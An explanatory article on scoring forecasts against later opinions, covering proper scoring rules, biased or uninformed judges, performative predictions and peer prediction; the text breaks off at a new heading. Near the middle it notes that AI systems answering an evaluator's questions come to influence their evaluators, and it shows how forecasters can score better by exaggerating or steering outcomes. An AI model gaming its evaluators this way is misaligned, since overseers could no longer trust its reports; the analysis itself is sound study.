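# Scoring forecasts against later opinions instead of events

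## What does it mean to score a forecast against an opinion?

Scoring a forecast means comparing a stated probability with something that becomes known later and expressing the gap as a number. Usually the comparison is with an event, such as a party winning or losing an election. But for many questions, no event ever settles the answer, the event comes decades later, or finding out what happened costs more than anyone will pay. People who run forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and surveys then compare the forecast with an opinion instead, such as a judge's conclusion, a panel's vote, a poll result or other forecasters' views. AI developers do something similar when they train a model on human evaluators' ratings of its answers.

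The *resolution* of a question is the rule that determines what a forecast is finally compared with. A *reference opinion* is the judgment, vote, poll result or forecast used in place of an observed outcome. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, whether or not anyone can observe it.

### An ordinary forecast

A typical event question comes from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a test for AI forecasters. As of 1 July 2026, how likely is it that the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter? Under the resolution rule, the answer comes from the Office for National Statistics, which publishes the estimate on 13 August.

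Two formulas for scoring forecasts are in wide use, the Brier score and the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write both as penalties, so lower is better. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of Yes and y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is Yes and 0.64 if it is No. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 0.22 (−ln 0.8) for Yes and 1.61 (−ln 0.2) for No. Of two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Work on training language models to forecast, such as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), starts from the same formulas.

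Both are *proper scoring rules*: a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their real probability. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. Let q be what the forecaster really believes and p what they report. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Frongillo and Waggoner's *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* gives the matching result for the log score, where the extra penalty for a false report is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief and report. This divergence measures the gap between two distributions and is zero only when they are the same.

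It is easy to write down a rule without this property. Here are the expected penalties for someone who believes 0.8, with the plain distance between forecast and outcome alongside:

| Report | Brier score | Log score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 |

If the penalty is simply the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster does best by pretending to be certain. Glenn Brier introduced the quadratic score, which squares that distance, in 1950 to stop forecasters from improving their scores by misreporting what they believe.

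The guarantee covers only people who maximise their expected score, which means people who are neutral about risk, as Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. It also does little to show which of two imperfect forecasters is better because, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, different proper rules can rank them differently even on unlimited data.

*Calibration* is a separate virtue. About 80% of the questions to which a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 turn out Yes. The usual check, which *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* also uses, sorts forecasts into ten bins and compares the average forecast in each bin with the rate of Yes answers. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, pair calibration with sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. Someone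 who forecasts Seattle's temperature every 4 July from the historical record for that date will be well calibrated, but the forecasts will be too spread out to be much use for planning that day.

The algebra above also holds when y is an opinion rather than an event. If a reviewer's verdict replaces the growth figure, the forecaster's best report is their real probability of that verdict. The scoring rule remains proper with respect to the reference opinion, but any connection with the truth has to come from something other than the rule.

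Even questions about events involve some opinion. One market asked whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader, and its rules covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". *Mantic Monday* questions whether getting stuck in an elevator for half an hour and missing a key meeting would count. At Kalshi, an American prediction market, a staff member decides such cases. That person is at least interpreting something everyone can see, which the judge of a harder question can't do.

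### Questions with no usable event

Counterfactuals are the clearest case of questions that no event can settle. If a government orders people to wear masks, no one can observe how many would have died without the order, and if it never does, no one can observe the order's effect. Forecasters can be asked to predict deaths with a mandate and deaths without one, then scored on whichever condition comes about, but the difference between the two answers is a misleading estimate of the mandate's effect. As Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring*, governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) warn of the same problem in conditional markets in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable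 Outcomes*. Karger, Monrad and colleagues prefer to ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, all else equal. That is the causal question policy-makers care about, but no outcome can settle it.

Other questions have outcomes that come too late to reward or correct anyone forecasting now. One of Karger and colleagues' examples is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Lehmann adds a worse case, in which the event itself prevents payment. If a firm asks an employee for the chance that it will go bankrupt this quarter, and promises to pay after the quarter ends, the employee collects only if the firm survives. The most profitable answer is therefore zero, whatever the real risk. The same holds for forecasts of global catastrophe.

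A third group contains questions that would take too much work to check in full. Someone could in principle establish whether a given social media post is misinformation, or whether a psychology experiment replicates, but nobody will do it for every post and every experiment. These questions are the most tractable, because people can still check a few of them carefully.

Other questions are about value. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) want forecasters to help decide which questions are worth asking, which explanations are worth considering and which policies are worth trying. More time or money would not uncover the answers to these, as it would in the misinformation case. It is debatable whether they have a ground truth, so a reference opinion may be all there is to score against.

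### Whose opinion?

The simplest reference opinion is one judge's later belief. *Part 2: Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an exploration in which the judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, and forecasters predicted how credible she would find each one after about 45 minutes of research. The organisers paid forecasters according to how much they beat the group's combined forecast of her answer.

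An expert panel spreads the judgment over more people. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national exercise in which panels grade the research of British university departments, with four stars as the top grade. In *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran a market on the 2014 REF results for 33 chemistry departments, in which 16 researchers and doctoral students took part.

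A forecast can also be scored against the combined opinions of many people. On Polymarket, another prediction market, traders can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*, the winner is whichever company leads the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. If the other tie-breakers don't settle a tie, alphabetical order does, which puts Google ahead of xAI. Traders are therefore betting on the leaderboard and the market's detailed rules, even though the headline is about the "best" model.

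Forecasters can also be scored against each other's forecasts. In Karger and colleagues' reciprocal scoring method, skilled forecasters are split into two groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast.

The last kind is a market's own final price. Kalshi used it to settle its market on whether Khamenei would leave office. He died in office, and under the rules, if a leader left solely through death, the market would pay the last price before the death. Michigan Public (2026) reports that traders who had expected a full payout received that price instead, and The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* puts it at 39.5% of the full amount. Kalshi could have settled on the event itself, but it did not want anyone to profit from a death. Lehmann recounts a more ordinary case, in which researchers had set up markets on whether psychology findings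 would replicate. When the replications took far longer than planned, the organisers paid out on final prices, and no participant objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence about markets that announce such a rule from the start, because these traders believed all along that they were betting on the replications.

### One claim, one reviewer, three aims

Suppose a paper claims that a tutoring programme raises pupils' test scores, and forecasters say today how likely it is that a reviewer will judge the claim sound a year from now. The reviewer is the judge, the verdict is the reference opinion, and whether the claim really is sound is the ground truth. Academics at three British universities made similar forecasts in Jisc's *prediction markets pilot* (2022), where they traded on the REF ratings of 170 individual research outputs.

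Suppose the forecasters all begin by thinking that half of such claims are sound. That shared starting point is a *common prior*. One of them, Ines, then looks through the paper's data and finds it tidy. This is her *signal*, a piece of private evidence that the others may lack. Say that 75% of sound papers have tidy data and only 50% of unsound ones do. Bayes' rule moves her from 0.5 to

(0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6.

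A colleague who had looked at the same data and found a mess would have ended at one third. In this model, two honest forecasters' reports differ only because their evidence differs, so anyone who knows the prior can work out the signal behind a report. Much of the theory relies on this. Srinivasan and colleagues explicitly assume that the prior is common, that everyone knows it is, and that different signals always lead to different probabilities. But Lehmann points to published datasets in which respondents start from very different priors.

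Ines also expects the reviewer to approve 90% of sound claims and, because he is a bit lenient, 40% of unsound ones. So her probability that he says "sound" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

Which number should she report? It depends on what the organiser is after, and people often run three different aims together.

The organiser may only want to predict the verdict. Then the opinion is the event, as in forecasting a poll, the answer is 0.70, and ordinary proper scoring works. The REF market was of this type. Its forecast for Cambridge's chemistry department was 3.54 out of 4, and the panel's grades worked out at exactly 3.54. Its forecast for Liverpool's was 2.85, but the panel's grades came to 3.50. Trading was thin, and 2.85 is not far from the 2.75 implied by the opening prices, before any bets. It was still a bad forecast of the panel's grades, whatever the real merits of chemistry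 at Liverpool.

Or the organiser may want Ines's honest view of the claim, which is 0.60. Journal editors want this kind of answer from referees, and drug companies want it from trial participants when they ask about side effects only the participants can feel. Scoring Ines on the verdict won't produce it, because under the Brier score she expects to lose an extra (0.70 − 0.60)², or 0.01, if she reports 0.60 instead of 0.70. The penalty is small, but it discourages her from answering the question the organiser meant to ask. Eliciting honest views takes different methods, most of which compare people's answers with one another.

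The third aim is the truth, which is different from both numbers. Ines can be honest and still wrong, because her evidence was weak or she misread it. To get from opinions to truth, an organiser needs either honest reports that together contain enough evidence, or a reviewer whose verdicts track soundness closely. How closely verdicts track soundness, and under what conditions, is a separate question. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call scores based on outcomes the gold standard and scores based on other forecasters' judgments the silver standard. They would trust silver-standard scores only after those scores had proved useful, for instance by helping to predict measurable indicators of the truth. It seems right to put the burden of proof on the silver standard.

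The reviewer might give a probability instead of a verdict, in which case the organiser can apply the squared penalty to the gap between his probability and Ines's. Frongillo and Waggoner note that squared error elicits the mean, so Ines should report the average of the probabilities she thinks he might give. If she thinks he is equally likely to give 0.9 or 0.3, her best report is 0.6, even though she is sure he won't give that figure.

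When forecasts are scored against a reviewer's opinions, calibration means that the probabilities match how often the reviewer approves claims, not how often the claims are sound. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound claims and 40% of unsound ones. If the reviewer approves exactly half of the claims a forecaster rated 0.5, those forecasts look perfectly calibrated on the usual chart, but only one in five of the claims is sound.

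## When does predicting a later opinion amount to predicting the truth?

As with Ines, a forecaster scored against a judge does best by reporting what they expect the judge to think. This matches the forecaster's own probability if the judge is calibrated, starts from the same prior and will know everything the forecaster knows. Real judges often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and simple arithmetic shows how far the forecast then is from the truth.

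### The best report is the expected opinion

Let p be the forecast, q the probability the judge later gives, and m the forecaster's expectation of q. Under squared error the expected penalty is

E[(p − q)²] = (p − m)² + Var(q).

As long as the judge never sees the forecast, the forecaster can't affect the variance, so the best p is m.

Cross-entropy extends the log score from events to opinions. For a forecast p and a later opinion q, the penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is linear in q, so taking the expectation replaces q with its mean, m. That gives the expected log score for an event of probability m, so the best p is again m. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an organiser could instead toss a coin that lands Yes with probability q and apply the log score to the toss. The forecaster's expected payment would be the same, but the toss would make the actual payment more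 random.

If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and q, the best report is the median of the judge's possible opinions, which can be far from the mean.

### When the judge knows everything the forecaster knows

Let s be the forecaster's evidence and t whatever else the judge will have learned by the time of judging. A calibrated judge with the same prior who knows both will hold q = P(Yes | s, t). The forecaster doesn't know t yet, so they average over it:

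E[q | s] = Σₜ P(t | s) · P(Yes | s, t) = Σₜ P(Yes and t | s) = P(Yes | s).

The last term is the forecaster's own probability. This is the *law of iterated expectations*, also called the martingale property because a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. If the forecaster expected further evidence to raise the probability on average, they should have raised it already.

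That line uses all three conditions. A common prior lets the same P stand for both people's beliefs. Calibration makes q the real conditional probability. The judge's information has to include s, or the sum doesn't simplify.

Suppose the reviewer of the tutoring claim now gives a probability instead of a verdict, and the prior is still 0.5. Omar, a forecaster, reruns the paper's analysis, a check that gives the right answer 80% of the time whether or not the claim is sound. The check favours the claim, so his honest forecast is 0.80.

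Suppose the reviewer never sees Omar's check and has only her own independent evidence, which is right 70% of the time. Her final opinion will be 0.70 or 0.30. Omar thinks her evidence will be favourable with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so his best report is the opinion he expects her to hold on average, 0.62 × 0.70 + 0.38 × 0.30 = 0.548, even though his own probability is 0.80.

| What the reviewer will go on | Her possible opinions | Omar's best report |
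|---|---|---|
| Her own 70% signal | 0.70 or 0.30 | 0.548 |
| Her own 95% signal | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.743 |
| Her 70% signal and Omar's check | 0.90 or 0.63 | 0.80 |
| The same, but she always ends 0.05 too high | 0.95 or 0.68 | 0.85 |

The reviewer with a 95% signal is much better at judging whether the claim is sound. But the weaker reviewer, who sees Omar's check, is better for getting an honest forecast from him. An organiser choosing a judge should consider access to the forecasters' evidence as well as skill.

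The result concerns the average of the judge's probabilities, and it may not hold if the forecaster is asked for something else. In the third row, the reviewer ends at 0.90 with probability 0.62 and at 0.63 otherwise. If the organiser penalises the absolute distance between Omar's forecast and the reviewer's final probability, Omar should report the median, 0.90. If the organiser instead scores him against the reviewer's Yes or No verdict, and she says Yes whenever her probability is above one half, she will always say Yes and Omar should forecast 1. Both forecasts are wrong about the claim, even though the reviewer is an ideal judge.

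The judge may not need to read the raw evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the martingale property as a known result from work on Aumann's agreement theorem, under which honest Bayesians with a common prior must hold equal opinions once those opinions are common knowledge. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* showed that two such people can come close to agreement in a conversation of reasonable length. In this model, an honest forecast reveals the signal behind it. A judge who hears every honest forecast once therefore has all the evidence, provided the signals are independent given the answer. This conclusion depends heavily on the forecasts being honest.

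### A judge who lacks the forecaster's evidence

The first lemma in Srinivasan and colleagues' paper gives the general size of the error. With a little rearranging, it becomes

expected opinion = p + (p̃ − p) × R.

Here p is the forecaster's honest probability, and p̃ is the probability the judge would reach using only the evidence the judge thinks the forecaster has. R is the share of the remaining uncertainty, measured by the variance, that the judge's own evidence should leave. A reviewer who doesn't know about Omar's check has p̃ = 0.5, where the variance is 0.25. Her 70% signal leaves a variance of 0.21, so R = 0.21/0.25 = 0.84. The error is therefore (0.5 − 0.8) × 0.84 = −0.252, which is the drop from 0.80 to 0.548.

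So Omar hedges towards the prior, and he hedges less when the judge will learn more. If she has ten independent 70% signals instead of one, his best report rises to 0.72. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least exponentially in the number of such signals. For these numbers, their bound guarantees an error below 0.01 once she has 53 signals. The bound is loose. At ten signals it allows an error of 0.39, but the actual error is 0.08.

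The signals must be independent given the answer. Ten reviewers who have all read the same press release have roughly one signal between them, so adding an eleventh such reviewer would not make Omar more candid.

An organiser who only wants to rank claims might not mind the hedging, because in this example it moves every forecast towards 0.5 without changing their order. But the order can change when the judge knows a lot about some claims and little about others. A well-supported claim in an obscure field can then get a lower forecast than a weaker claim in a familiar one.

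A later opinion is a worse guide to the truth if the judge is also trying to match the forecaster. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) studies schemes that reward two people for giving similar answers. Its main example is the ESP game, in which two players see the same image and score when both type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", since the other player may not know what a woodcock is.

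Waggoner and Chen prove that schemes that pay players for matching each other's reports elicit *common knowledge*, which is what both players know, both know that both know, and so on without end. If Omar and the reviewer are each paid under squared error for matching the other, he first predicts her honest opinion and reports 0.548. She anticipates this and reports 0.512. He anticipates her report and moves to 0.503. Their reports approach 0.5, the prior, which is all the information they have in common. Waggoner and Chen prove that when players report means under squared error, this reasoning always converges to the average implied by common knowledge.

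Asking for the most likely answer can lead players to agree on a less likely one. In another example, the answer is a star with probability 0.40 and a triangle with probability 0.60, and the triangle cases split into a 0.35 group and a 0.25 group. The first player can always tell star from triangle, but the second can tell only whether the case is in the 0.25 group. When it isn't, the second player leans towards star, which has probability 0.40 against 0.35 for the remaining triangles. On seeing a triangle, the first player reasons that the second will probably say "star", and so says "star" too. The second player then does best by always saying "star" as well. Both end up saying "star" every time, even in the 0.25 group, where they both know the answer is a triangle.

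Waggoner and Chen show that if the organiser doesn't check answers and assumes nothing about who knows what, no payment rule can guarantee strict incentives to reveal anything finer than common knowledge. Their proof considers one well-informed player and others who know nothing. The others answer the same way whatever the first player has seen, so the organiser can't use their answers to reward that player for revealing it.

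### Beauty contests

John Maynard Keynes described a similar problem in 1936. He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and whoever comes closest to the average choice wins. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and tries to guess "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes thought some people carried this reasoning to a fourth or fifth level and beyond.

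*Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows that the law of iterated expectations holds for one person thinking about their own later beliefs but generally fails for average opinion. Today's average forecast of tomorrow's average forecast generally differs from today's average forecast of the outcome itself.

Suppose everyone sees a public estimate y of some quantity whose true value is θ, and each person also has a private estimate with its own random error. Write w for the weight a sensible person gives the private estimate. When a large group averages its forecasts, the private errors cancel, which leaves (1 − w)y + wθ. If people then forecast that average, and forecast the average of those forecasts, and so on for k rounds, the result is

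(1 − wᵏ)y + wᵏθ.

Suppose past studies suggest that a tutoring programme raises scores by 2 points, the true gain is 10, and private and public estimates are equally reliable, so w is one half. The average forecast of the gain is 6 points. The average forecast of that average is 4, and further rounds give 3 and then 2.5. Each round halves the weight on private estimates. The public estimate keeps its influence because everyone has seen it, so it predicts other people's opinions well even when it is far from the programme's true effect.

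In Allen and colleagues' market model, traders hold an asset for one period and then sell it to the next generation, so they care more about the next price than the final value. As a result, prices lean towards public information and respond slowly to changes in what the asset is worth. Allen and colleagues assumed a short horizon to bring out this effect, and a trader who holds the asset until it pays out has less reason to guess what later traders will pay for it.

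A long chain of judges can avoid this loss of information if each judge inherits all the evidence of the people before them. The law of iterated expectations then applies at every link, and the forecast at the start of the chain is still honest.

### Biased judges

A forecaster who can predict a judge's bias will add it to his forecast. If a reviewer always ends 0.05 too high, Omar reports 0.85 instead of 0.80. Random error is much less harmful. If she is equally likely to end 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, his best report is still 0.80, and her error only adds 0.0025 to his expected squared penalty.

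A different prior is also a bias from Omar's point of view, even when neither he nor the reviewer has made a mistake in reasoning. Suppose the reviewer sees his check and weighs it correctly, but starts by thinking only 30% of such claims are sound. She will end at 0.80 or 0.42, depending on her own evidence, and Omar should report 0.66.

If the organiser knows that the bias is always 0.05, they can subtract it, but bias usually varies. A reviewer might be too generous to education research and too harsh on economics by the same amount, and then a chart of her record over both fields could look perfectly calibrated. Forecasters can see which field a paper is in, so their forecasts will follow her bias in each. The proof therefore requires the judge to be calibrated within every group of cases that the forecasters can tell apart, not just overall.

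### When the forecast moves the judge

In the table above, the reviewer who leads Omar to report 0.80 sees his actual check. If she instead saw only his forecast and took it at face value, he could choose what she believes about his evidence.

Imagine that some checks are more decisive than his, so that she would also find a report of 0.95 believable. Here are his expected cross-entropy penalties if he reports honestly and if he exaggerates:

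| Accuracy of the reviewer's own signal | Omar reports 0.80 | Omar reports 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.64 |

A forecaster scored against a later judge's opinion can lower his penalty by exaggerating if the judge sees his forecast and moves toward it. When her own evidence is weak, exaggerating cuts his penalty by more than half. Her opinion rises to about 0.94 on average, and two confident opinions that roughly agree score better than two hesitant ones that agree exactly. Exaggerating still lowers his penalty when her own signal is 95% accurate.

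If the organiser hides the forecast from the judge, she lacks the forecaster's evidence, and he goes back to hedging towards the prior. If she sees it, he exaggerates. Both problems weaken as the judge gets more independent evidence that the forecaster can't see, which is the idea behind the self-resolving market that Srinivasan and colleagues propose. But a tiny exaggeration would still raise his expected score against almost any judge. They rule this out by assuming that evidence comes in a finite number of distinct kinds, so that a forecast slightly above the honest one matches no evidence anyone could have. Real evidence rarely fits that assumption, though they also show that the most a forecaster can gain by lying shrinks towards zero.

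The same trouble arises with *performative* forecasts, which change the events they predict. The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the forecaster has no control over how uncertain the outcome is. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

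If a reviewer reads the forecast before giving a verdict, the forecaster can sometimes score better by being slightly inaccurate. For example, a reviewer might approve with probability 0.60 after reading a forecast of 0.60, with that probability rising by 0.03 for every extra 0.10 in the forecast. The only accurate forecast is then 0.60, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. But a forecast of 0.675 raises the chance of approval to about 0.62, which makes the verdict slightly more predictable and cuts the expected penalty to 0.238, the lowest available.

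In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the best-scoring report is usually inaccurate. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after its own effects. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they find situations with exactly one fixed point where some other report scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

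More encouragingly, they also construct scoring rules for Yes/No questions that bring the best report as close to accurate as anyone likes. But these rules make the stakes very uneven, with perhaps millions of dollars depending on accuracy for probabilities near two thirds and a few cents for those near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and random linear effects, the best report under the Brier score was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities. These were toy models in which forecasts often had a lot of influence, so that figure isn't an estimate for any real judge.

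There may also be several accurate forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money, and readers react to the prediction. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out accurate. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% score equally well and better than 60%, so the score doesn't favor the forecast that saves the bank. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in its model.

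Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is too high because it triggers the extra care, and any other forecast is too low. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so the patient doesn't get the extra care.

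One remedy is to ask for a forecast under each possible response. Boeken and colleagues show that this restores a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. But it doesn't ensure that forecasters report that answer. In the hospital example, a forecaster can honestly give a 90% chance of death without care and falsely give an even higher chance with care, so that the patient goes untreated. The forecaster then gets a good score, because an untreated patient's death is easier to predict than a treated patient's outcome.

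Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with their own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome, because this raises the others' scores just as much. His main proof makes the strong assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, although models trained this way in a toy environment did predict more accurately.

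This kind of competition should also help when forecasts are scored against a judge's later opinion, at least if the forecasts affect which evidence she looks at. Having many forecasters may help too, since Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market's forecast comes close to a fixed point when each trader has little weight. Neither helps much when one forecaster supplies most of what the judge hears, as AI systems that answer an evaluator's questions often do. A later section covers how these systems come to influence their evaluators.

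### Reflection and deference

Philosophers reached the same questions by asking how people should treat their own later opinions. Under Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, your current probability for a claim, given that you will later assign it probability x, should be x. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) describes this as treating your future self as an expert, and the same condition can apply to any adviser.

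If Omar treats the reviewer as an expert, his probability for a claim is x whenever he supposes that she will end at x. His overall probability is then the average of the x's, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is, which is also his expectation of her opinion. So a forecaster who treats the judge as an expert in this sense has nothing to gain from misreporting his own probability, as long as the forecast doesn't influence her.

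The counterexamples to reflection correspond to the ways a judge can fail. Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive. He shouldn't adopt that confidence now, because his later self will be a biased judge. Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year, so his later self will lack evidence he has now. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens.

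In a third example from Elga's paper, you are waiting for a train that has a 50% chance of coming and will arrive in exactly one hour if it does. You have no watch. After 55 minutes you will suspect that the hour has passed, and your confidence that the train is coming will have dropped to, say, 40%. You can already predict this drop, but it gives you no reason to lower your probability now. Someone forecasting your opinion at 55 minutes should still say 40%. Forecasts of a slow scientific project would be too low in the same way if the judge mistook a delay for bad news.

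Elga handles missing evidence by distinguishing experts from *gurus*. You adopt an expert's probability as it stands, but with a guru you adopt the probability they would have if they also knew what you know. His example is a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds. You trust her judgment, but she lacks this information, so you ask what probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. For Omar, this would mean scoring his forecast against the opinion the reviewer would form after seeing his check. That works if the organiser can show her the check, and it's the honest version of the third row in his table.

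Even so, Elga thinks full deference is rarely right. If his weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude she had gone mad. Nobody can be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers, either. The theorem therefore describes a limiting case, and a forecaster with ordinary doubts about the judge will expect the judge's opinions to differ somewhat from their own probability.

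*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) raises a more technical problem. Reflection is impossible to satisfy if the expert is *modest*, meaning less than certain that their own opinions are the ones worth deferring to. When you suppose that the expert holds particular opinions, you are certain that they hold them. The expert isn't certain of this, so you can't adopt all of their opinions.

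On their alternative definition, you defer to someone when, for any decision, you would rather let them decide using their probabilities than decide using your own. They prove that this is equivalent to *Total Trust*, the condition that your estimate of any quantity, supposing the expert's estimate of it is at least t, should also be at least t. It's also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on any reasonable measure.

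This condition seems closer to what an organiser wants from a judge, but it differs from the test that scoring relies on, which is whether your probability matches your expectation of the expert's. Dorst and colleagues note that such a match is neither necessary nor sufficient for deference. Suppose a reviewer gives a claim 0.2 whenever it is sound and 0.8 whenever it is unsound. A forecaster with no evidence, at 0.5, expects her to say 0.5 on average, so honest reporting is optimal even though she is always on the wrong side. If the forecaster then finds evidence that raises their probability to 0.8, their best report falls to 0.32.

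A reviewer might give 0.9 to every sound claim and 0.2 to every unsound one, while a forecaster gives every claim 0.5. The reviewer is always closer to the truth, and the forecaster would do well to let her choose all their bets. Yet the forecaster expects her to say 0.55 on average, so a forecaster scored against her opinion should report 0.55 instead of their own probability of 0.5.

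## How can honest answers be rewarded when no one knows the right answer?

Some organisers want Ines's own view of a claim rather than her forecast of a reviewer's verdict, and many have no trusted reviewer. They have only several people's answers, which they can't check. *Peer prediction* methods score each person's answer by its statistical relation to other people's answers. The better versions make honesty each person's best choice, as long as the others are honest too.

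### Paying for agreement

The simplest method is *output agreement*, which rewards two people whenever they give the same answer, as the ESP game does. It fails when an honest person expects to be in the minority. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced peer prediction to deal with this problem. In its example, a buyer has a bad experience with an eBay seller who has an excellent record. She still expects the next buyer to be happy, so she would leave a good review if eBay paid her for agreeing with that buyer.

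In their numerical example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. High-quality products satisfy 85% of raters and low-quality ones satisfy 45%. A dissatisfied rater should be 79% sure that the quality is low, but she should still put the chance that the next rater is satisfied at 54%. If she wants to match that rater, she should say she was satisfied.

### Turning a report into a forecast

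Miller and colleagues also compare a rater with another rater, but they convert the first rater's report into probabilities before comparing. She reports only what she observed. The organiser uses her report to calculate how likely a second rater is to give each possible answer, then uses a proper scoring rule to score those probabilities against the second rater's actual answer.

Suppose Ines and Omar each review the same paper, which is good or bad with equal probability. Each reviewer's impression is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if Ines thinks the paper is good, the probability that Omar does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The organiser therefore treats "good" from Ines as a forecast that Omar will say "good" with probability 0.68, and "bad" as a forecast of 0.32.

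Here the log score is a reward instead of a penalty, so numbers closer to zero are better. If Ines thinks the paper is good and Omar is honest, she can expect

- 0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 = −0.627 if she says "good"
- 0.68 ln 0.32 + 0.32 ln 0.68 = −0.898 if she says "bad".

Omar's answer is used in place of the event, so the usual guarantee for proper scoring rules still applies. Honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour if everyone else keeps theirs the same. The method also works for the dissatisfied rater, who expects a score of −0.69 if she admits she is dissatisfied and −0.75 if she doesn't. She no longer has to match the next rater's answer, and she doesn't need to do any arithmetic, because her honest answer lets the organiser make the right forecast.

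The organiser can get people to do the work by paying enough per point. If Ines says "good" without reading the paper, her expected score is −0.763, so reading it raises her expected score by 0.136. If she values the effort of reading at a dollar, the organiser needs to pay at least $7.40 per point. Adding a constant to every payment keeps them all positive without changing anyone's incentives.

All of this requires the organiser to know the prior and the reviewers' accuracy, and the reviewers to agree with those figures. Suppose Ines privately believes that 90% of papers in this field are good. This one strikes her as bad, but she still thinks Omar will say "good" with probability 0.62. The organiser would turn her honest "bad" into a forecast of 0.32 and a false "good" into 0.68, which is much closer to what she believes, so she would expect to score better by lying. Miller and colleagues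 suggest asking reviewers for such beliefs separately, preferably before they see the item.

A similar problem arises when a reviewer knows something about her peer that the organiser doesn't ask about. Miller and colleagues mention Canice Prendergast's model of yes-men, in which an employee has his own opinion of a project and some idea of what the boss will think. If the organiser scores the employee's report against the boss's opinion, no scoring formula can separate what the employee thinks from what he expects the boss to think, and he will partly say what he thinks the boss wants to hear.

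The order of reporting also matters. If reviewers report in turn and the organiser scores each against the next, the last reviewer has no one to be scored against and so no reason to be honest. Then the one before her has no reason either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by collecting the last few reports in secret and scoring them in a ring. With ten reviewers, for example, the eighth is scored against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth.

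### When everyone says "good"

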